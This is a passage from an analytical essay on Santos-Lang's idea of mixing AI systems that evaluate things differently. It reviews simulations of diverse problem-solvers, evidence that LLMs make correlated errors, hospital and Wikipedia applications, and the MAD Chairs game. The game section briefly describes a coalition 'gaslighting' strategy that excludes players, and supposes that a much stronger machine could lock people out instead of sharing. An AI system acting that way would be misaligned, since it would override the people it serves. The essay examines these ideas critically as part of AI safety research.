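Lu Hong and Scott Page made a more general argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their problem solvers search a ring of numbered positions for the one with the highest value. Each solver checks the position a certain number of steps ahead, moves there if its value is higher, and stops when it can't improve.

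Suppose six positions form a ring, so that position 1 follows position 6, and their values, in order, are 20, 50, 40, 60, 100 and 10. Searcher A always looks one step ahead. From position 1 it moves to position 2 and stops there with 50, because the next value is only 40. Over all six starting points, A averages 75. Searcher B looks two steps ahead and does better, averaging 80, but it gets stuck at position 4, with a value of 60, whenever it starts from an even-numbered position.

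Adding a second B does not help, because it gets stuck in the same place. But A can move from position 4 to position 5, where the value is 100. If A and B take turns, they reach 100 from every starting point. So B, the best searcher, gains more from working with A, a worse searcher, than with another B.

In the full simulation, Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 random values and gave each searcher three step sizes between 1 and 12. The ten best searchers averaged 92.56 as a team, while ten randomly chosen searchers averaged 94.53. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will beat a group of the best individuals.

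The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem needed an extra assumption, that no two solutions have the same value, and argued that even the corrected version was trivial. Its conditions guarantee that wherever one searcher gets stuck, another can improve. They also guarantee that the group of "best" individuals consists of clones of one searcher who sometimes fails, so it is no surprise that the varied group wins. Thompson thought the simulation showed only that randomness can improve a search, which was already well known, and that nobody should draw conclusions about human diversity from it.

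Her criticism also applies to the six-position ring, since the values above were chosen so that A could rescue B. The example shows that diversity can help, but not how often it does. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues later found, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), that the best searchers do better on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring positions have similar values and skill on one problem carries over to another. Medicine is probably more like a smooth landscape than a ring of random numbers.

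Thompson's point about randomness fits Santos-Lang's argument well, because Santos-Lang recommends gadflies as a source of randomness. But Hong and Page's searchers all seek the highest value, accept any improvement, and differ only in where they look.

### Scientists with different standards

*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) comes closer to Santos-Lang's question, because its simulated scientists disagree about what counts as an improvement. In the main version, 30 scientists each pick a research approach made up of ten either-or choices, so there are 1,024 possible approaches. A scientist scores each of the ten choices between 0 and 1, and the approach's score is the average. The score of each choice also depends on five of the others, so changing one can raise or lower several scores at once.

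In every round, each scientist changes one component and keeps the change if her own score goes up. She then looks at the approaches her colleagues share and switches to any she rates above her own. Michelini and Osorio varied the probability that scientists disagree about the score of a component in a given combination, from 0 (everyone has the same standards) to 1. They ran each setting 500 times, with 150 rounds per run, and measured success by the scientists' average rating of their own final approaches.

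Diverse communities could beat uniform ones once this probability reached about 0.3, but only if everyone communicated with everyone else and shared even the approaches they had tried and rejected. Michelini and Osorio use approaches with only three components to explain why. One scientist starts at 011, tries 111, and settles on 010, which she likes better. A colleague with other standards would have loved 111, but may never hear of it if she shares only her favourite. A third scientist who has no use for 111 won't pass it on either, because he won't adopt it.

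Even with full sharing, uniform communities did better for the first 30 to 40 rounds. When scientists disagreed about 30% of the scores, a uniform community still won if each disputed score had at most two rival views, but lost if it could have up to ten. Michelini and Osorio assumed that communication uses no resources and always succeeds. They note that real scientists have little reason to publicise their failures, although everyone would benefit if they all did.

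Whether diversity helps depends most on how success is measured. When Michelini and Osorio judged everyone by one scientist's standards, treating those as correct, diverse communities never beat uniform ones, and did worse on average as diversity increased. This complicates the case for diversity in a hospital. The simulation supports collaboration among staff who want different but equally legitimate things, but if success means that patients survive, it favours a team that agrees on that standard.

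It also tests a narrower kind of diversity than Santos-Lang has in mind. All the simulated scientists try to maximise a score, so they resemble negotiators with different goals. None of them follows a fixed rule regardless of the score, favours a particular colleague, or makes random changes and keeps them.

### How different today's AI systems are

Santos-Lang warned that economies of scale favour mass-producing a single design. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come from several competing companies, but their output is often similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both made a mistake gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. The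 more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

A second opinion is less valuable when models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases in the same way, the vote is wrong in 20% of cases, no better than a single model.

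Models give similar answers even to questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the responses described time as either a river or a weaver.

The models differ more when values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues gave 12 leading models many requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Some of the differences were between companies, with Anthropic's Claude models giving more weight to ethical responsibility and Google's Gemini models to emotional depth.

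Experiments with teams of models have had mixed results. Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, studied systems in which one model merges the answers of several others. Merging repeated answers from the single best model worked better than merging answers from different models, by 6.6% on a common test of how well models follow instructions, because including weaker models lowered quality more than variety raised it. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five ways of having models debate a question. Debates between copies of one model often produced no better answers than that model alone, but debates improved when they included different models. The two studies suggest that mixing models helps when they are about equally good and make different mistakes.

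But models can differ in their mistakes, opinions and priorities and still use the same kind of evaluation. Santos-Lang classifies a system by whatever ultimately controls it. Companies train nearly all of these models to raise a measured score, first for predicting text and then for giving answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This makes them look like negotiators, although they also contain a random element that varies their wording, and many have written principles to follow. Claude and Gemini may rank two values differently because their makers rewarded different answers, just as two trading machines may differ because one owner wants quick profits and the other wants safe ones.

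A direct test of Santos-Lang's claim would take equally capable models and have each decide in a different way. One might apply fixed rules, another favour the patient it has the most information about, a third pursue a measured result, and a fourth propose random alternatives. Researchers could compare this mixed group with four copies of its best member on the same cases. Li's and Zhang's teams mixed models from different makers, so their studies don't settle whether mixing ways of deciding would help.

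## Could the mixture be managed? Three applications, the objections and the author's later work

Santos-Lang ended his chapter with three technologies that he thought already let different kinds of evaluation work together: a score for heart disease risk, prediction markets, and open projects such as Wikipedia and Linux. Each involves an institution run by people rather than a team of robots, and the institution's rules determine how much room there is for other ways of deciding.

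### A risk score, a market and an encyclopedia

The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, publishes standards called HEDIS. Santos-Lang complained that HEDIS "blatantly discriminates" against every type except the institutional, because it makes doctors apply standard rules to treatment. The committee was developing an alternative for heart disease, the Global Cardiovascular Risk score, which would allow treatment plans based on each patient's risk.

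Suppose a man of 45 has a blood pressure of 142 and no other risk factors, while a woman of 70 has diabetes and a reading of 138. Under a rule to get everybody below 140, the doctor would treat the man. Under a calculation of risk, the doctor would probably treat the woman, who is much more likely to have a stroke. Santos-Lang wrote that machines that calculate personal treatment plans had produced better health outcomes than the standard rules. But David Eddy and colleagues, whose 2011 study he cites, estimated the benefit from existing patient records and did not treat anyone.

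Fixed targets were still in use a decade after Santos-Lang wrote, when HEDIS measured the share of patients with high blood pressure who had got it below 140/90. Even if the score had completely replaced fixed targets, it would not have created an ecosystem, because every doctor would have been maximising the same number. Santos-Lang's case depends on the two standards coexisting, so that a doctor can choose between them. This is a modest kind of diversity, and the committee would still set both standards.

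His second example is the prediction market, where people and machines bet on future events, such as a flu outbreak, and the price serves as a forecast. Santos-Lang especially liked markets that use a pricing rule by the economist Robin Hanson. Under this rule, a trader who moves the market's probability from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if it doesn't. Here b sets the size of the stakes, and a negative result is a loss.

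Say the market puts the chance of an outbreak at 30%, a trader believes it is 50%, and b is 100 points. If she moves the price to 50%, she gains 51 points if the outbreak comes and loses 34 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain about 9 points. If she exaggerates and moves it to 70%, she is equally likely to gain or lose 85 points, so her expected gain is zero. She does best by entering the probability she believes.

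Santos-Lang argued that this limits institutional evaluation, because traders can win only by learning and exploring. But it rewards every trader for the same measurable thing, so such a market is a negotiator by his own test of what ultimately controls a system. He noted that some markets use play money or cap winnings to keep negotiators from dominating. Those measures limit how much a successful trader can collect but don't change what the market rewards.

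He was right that machines could join in. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, people and bots enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, without trading. The site also compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of bots.

These contests show machines joining an institution that people built, but not that a mixture helps, because neither team being compared is mixed. To test the ecosystem approach, someone would have to add bots to the professionals' team and see whether the mixed team beat both the professionals alone and the bots alone.

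Santos-Lang's third example was open projects. Contributors give up property rights, which he believed would restrain negotiators, and many readers catch each other's errors. He thought medical databases open to both people and machines "could be the ultimate ecosystem approach". He cited a 2008 dissertation on creating Wikipedia articles automatically as an example of what machines could contribute.

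English Wikipedia has since moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025 its editors agreed that administrators could quickly delete pages that a language model had obviously written and nobody had checked. In March 2026 they barred contributors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. The Linux kernel project is more permissive. Its guidance allows contributors to write code with the help of AI assistants, but only a person may sign a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for it.

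Under both sets of rules, the machine is a tool with no standing to disagree with the people who use it. Wikipedia also has a long-standing policy against original research, so a gadfly of any kind would do badly there. Santos-Lang could still defend the restrictions, because he warned in 2014 that a single lineage of problem-solvers could upset an ecosystem as an invasive species does. Language models tend to write alike, and a large volume of their text could drive out human contributors. On this view, although it is far from the future he described, Wikipedia's editors are protecting diversity by keeping most of the machines out.

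### Who keeps the balance

Santos-Lang expected computer scientists to find work as "diversity officers", who would protect evaluative diversity as ecosystem managers protect biodiversity. But he also argued that computer systems lack this diversity because the people who commission them are natural negotiators, who "aim to take control". The same people would appoint a hospital's diversity officer. If they gave her a target, such as equal numbers of all four types, she would be calculating an ideal mix, which is the mistake he blamed for the fires in American forests.

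His best reply uses the same example of forests. Modern managers, he wrote, regularly re-examine what they consider optimal and do not expect to reduce an ecosystem to a mathematical model. A diversity officer could work this way without knowing the best mix. She might insist that no single kind of machine check every prescription, then review the results each year and adjust. But she would need the power to block a purchase and would have to use it against her own employers.

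Testing a hospital's nurses would also give managers a new basis for discrimination. Santos-Lang says that research with the GRINSQ has confirmed that people discriminate against each other by evaluative type. Few managers would promote a nurse identified as a gadfly after reading that gadflies are more often accused of crime. Santos-Lang released the quiz into the public domain in the hope that students would discover the diversity of their own families, and he did not propose it as a hiring test.

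He also hoped that his seven arguments would restrain everyone. Because each type has a flaw that makes it need the others, the full set offers "mutually assured embarrassment", and people who keep it in mind will treat one another with humility. The prospect of embarrassment might restrain a hospital executive, but it won't restrain a trading program, because a program cannot be embarrassed.

### Favouritism, chance and blame

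A relational machine on a ward would treat some patients better than others. Often that is harmless or kind, as when a robot spends longer with a confused patient it knows well. But it would be wrong for the robot to give that patient the last intensive care bed because it knew him better. Santos-Lang warns that individual attempts at compassion can turn into cronyism. His answer would be to surround the relational machine with other types, including an institutional one that allocates the beds by medical need.

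The same answer can apply to gadflies. Medicine already uses chance in a controlled way in randomised trials, where researchers assign treatments at random because nobody yet knows which is better. An ethics committee approves the plan first. A gadfly could suggest unusual treatments for doctors to study without giving any patient a random dose.

These safeguards are sensible, but they require Santos-Lang to give up part of his theory. If an institutional machine can always overrule the relational one on beds and the gadfly on doses, one type rules the others wherever the stakes are highest. He would have to say that no type rules completely, since the relational machine still decides how to spend its time and the gadfly still influences research. That position is reasonable, but it leaves the most dangerous decisions to fixed rules.

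Disagreement between machines also makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm. Suppose one machine tells a nurse to withhold a drug because the dose exceeds a limit, and another urges her to give it because this patient has tolerated it before. Whichever advice she follows, a lawyer can ask why she ignored the other. In his 2002 paper, Santos-Lang had already considered doctors' fear of being sued for ignoring a machine, and doctors would face that problem routinely if they worked with a team of machines designed to disagree.

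His later work suggests that the whole team is responsible. In "Corporantia" (2018), according to its abstract on PhilPeople, he questions the assumption that moral consciousness occurs in individual brains and robots, and explores whether it might exist at a level above them. If it does, asking which machine was to blame may be like asking which of a person's neurons was to blame for a lie. But a dead patient's family needs someone who can explain the decision, pay compensation and change the procedure, and a group mind with no legal standing can't do any of these things.

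Santos-Lang's comparison with a courtroom is more helpful here. Lawyers on both sides put their arguments on record, and a hospital could keep a record of what each machine advised and why the nurse chose as she did. Investigators would then learn more than they could from a single machine that had settled the conflict internally. The hospital could also borrow the Linux rule and make one person sign each decision. The machines could still give conflicting advice, but a person would have the final authority.

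The remaining danger is that one type takes over gradually, without anyone choosing it. Santos-Lang says negotiators produce the greatest measurable results, so a hospital that buys whatever scores best will keep buying negotiators. In 2014 he replied that a species that destroys its ecosystem loses its own viability, and that an intelligence with no peers may be equally pointless. This might be true in the long run, but an invasive species can do enormous damage before it starts to suffer, and the problem would deter only a machine that foresaw it.

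### A game with too few chairs

In 2025 Santos-Lang and Homan argued instead that a sufficiently intelligent machine would share because sharing is the better strategy. They based this argument on a game called MAD Chairs, which has more players than chairs. In each round every player picks a chair, and a player wins only if nobody else picked the same one.

MAD Chairs is a variation on the game in a 2012 paper by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock about passengers choosing lifeboats, according to *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly*, a post by the author who presented the work at the AAMAS 2025 conference. In MAD Chairs, players choose many times and each lifeboat has only one seat. The post compares the game to merging in traffic and to being heard in a public conversation.

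With five players and four chairs, at most three players can win. If three sit alone, the other two must share the last chair, and if four tried to sit alone, the fifth would have to spoil one of their seats. Santos-Lang and Homan compare three ways of deciding who loses:

- Under caste, players keep a fixed ranking. The top three might always take chairs A, B and C, leaving the other two to collide at D in every round.
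- Turn-taking players keep account of who has done favours for whom, and those who have won more than their share take the losing seats. Over five rounds, each player can win three times and lose twice, a win rate of 60%.
- Gaslighting players form a coalition with as many members as there are chairs. In the secure version, they secretly reshuffle the chairs among themselves each round, so the player they exclude can't retaliate against anyone in particular.

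In the last case, the excluded player always loses but spoils one chair. Three of the four members of the coalition win each round, so each wins 75% of the time. A selfish player would therefore rather be in a successful coalition than take turns. But the advantage disappears as more players are left out, because each one can spoil another chair.

There is also a better form of turn-taking if players may sit out a round. With five players and four chairs, one rests and the other four all win, so each player wins 80% of the time. The win rates for four chairs are as follows:

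| Players | Plain turn-taking | Secure gaslighting, for members | Turn-taking with sitting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 43% | 25% | 57% |

With n players and m chairs, the second-to-last column is (2m−n)/m and the last is m/n. Turn-taking with sitting out does better whenever n and m differ, because m/n > (2m−n)/m simplifies to (n−m)² > 0.

But the comparison assumes that the excluded player keeps spoiling chairs. If he gives up, all four members of the coalition win every round and do better than any turn-taker. A player who never wins has little reason to keep playing except to force a change.

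The paper's main theorem covers only caste and turn-taking, not gaslighting. According to the theorem, if each player switches strategy exactly when doing so would improve his total future results, everyone will end up effectively taking turns. The proof starts with the lowest-ranked player who still follows the caste system. Any turn-takers ranked below him take the popular chairs, including his, so he always loses. He would do better if everyone took turns, so he switches. The next lowest player is then in the same position, and so on up to the top.

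The lowest player gains from this only if those above him follow, so he has to foresee the whole chain of conversions. Santos-Lang and Homan say that the proof concerns a population of perfectly intelligent players and does not predict what real people would do. They also argue that no other strategy could beat turn-taking, because anyone who could gain by abandoning it but chose not to would be doing the others a favour, and with accurate accounts he would be compensated. This argument suggests how a broader proof might go, and the gaslighting figures show why one is needed.

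The game also gives every player the same power to spoil a chair. A machine that could lock people out of the room would not need to take turns with them. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about machines much stronger than us, which are the ones that worry people most.

Santos-Lang and Homan also asked five language models to advise players in the game with four chairs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, GPT-4o mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-V3. Each model received the results of three rounds and had to recommend a choice for every player in the next round, then in later rounds. GPT-4o mini and QwQ did not even get the largest possible number of winners each round. Claude and Gemini devised rules that the paper shows to be inferior. DeepSeek found a rule but could not justify it well enough to persuade other intelligent players to follow it.

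Santos-Lang and Homan called these experiments preliminary. All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The post on the conference talk also suggests giving models the proof as a shortcut.

### One best strategy, or many

Santos-Lang and Homan say their finding encourages them to "prune" AI designs that tend towards caste or gaslighting. They want websites, called strategy optimizers, that run constant tournaments and publish the best-known strategy for each game. A self-driving car could look up the current champion before deciding how to merge. Anyone who disliked the car's behaviour could train 50 new programs to challenge the champion, and if the programs won, their strategy would spread to cars around the world.

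This can be read as continuing the 2014 defence of diversity. Users keep training challengers, so a rule nobody had considered could replace the champion at any time. The arrangement resembles Santos-Lang's trading machine, except that the changes come from people all over the world rather than from a mutator. On his website, Santos-Lang calls this programme of AI competitions a "diversification approach to intelligence engineering". Pruning may also protect diversity, if the designs it removes are those that would have pushed out all the others.

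But the trading machine was a negotiator, and by the same reasoning so is a strategy optimizer. The optimizer's tournaments reward one measurable thing, and every car then adopts the winning strategy. A relational driver who always lets her neighbours go first would lose the tournament, even if her neighbours appreciated it. In 2014 Santos-Lang wanted software to be capable of intractable disagreement, but in 2025 he and Homan recommended automatic upgrades to the best-known norms, arguing that these would settle disputes more sustainably than voting, deliberation or war.

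The second reading fits the proposal better. Strategy optimizers use diversity to find the best strategy and then remove that diversity from daily life, whereas Santos-Lang wanted to preserve it in the 2014 article. He had been moving in this direction for some time. In his 2022 essay "The Method of Convergent Realism", he asked what a technology would need in order to converge on the truth, including moral truth. In a later paper, according to its abstract, he, Stefan Penczynski and Amir Jafarzadeh suggest that AI might deserve blame if it never serves as our "moral and social leader". That role seems at odds with an ecosystem in which no type rules the rest.

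He could reconcile the two positions by keeping the shared rule narrow. Drivers with very different values all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, and machines that evaluate differently could all follow a rule of taking turns for scarce things while differing on everything else. This would also protect the minority types, which would get their turn regardless of how the other types evaluated them.

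But turn-taking requires players to agree on what counts as a favour. Santos-Lang and Homan discuss a household that runs short of both nice plates and nice cups. Those with the best claim to plates might want one plate favour to be worth two cup favours, while those with the best claim to cups might want one cup favour to be worth ten plate favours. In a hospital, staff might disagree about how many weekends off make up for working at Christmas. According to the paper, its approach to AI safety doesn't require anyone to determine values, but somebody has to set these exchange rates, and the types would probably set them differently.

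It may also be hard to keep the rule narrow. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* is a post summarising "The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division", a study of AI tournaments. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written by language models. The post reports that people who ignore AI advice lose more as more people follow it, and that those who follow it gain an economic incentive to ban independent choice. It adds that turn-taking is too complicated for people to track unaided, and that in unpublished tests human players failed to take turns and came into conflict over whether to follow the advice.

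The tournaments simulate simple games, and the post gives no figures for the human tests. But if the pattern holds outside the simulations, a driver who wants to decide for herself will be under pressure from everyone whose car follows the champion. According to *AI threatens to orchestrate sustainable social reform*, another post by the presenter, the conference audience had a related worry about what would happen if everyone could cheat in every social situation, as some chess players do by letting a computer choose their moves.
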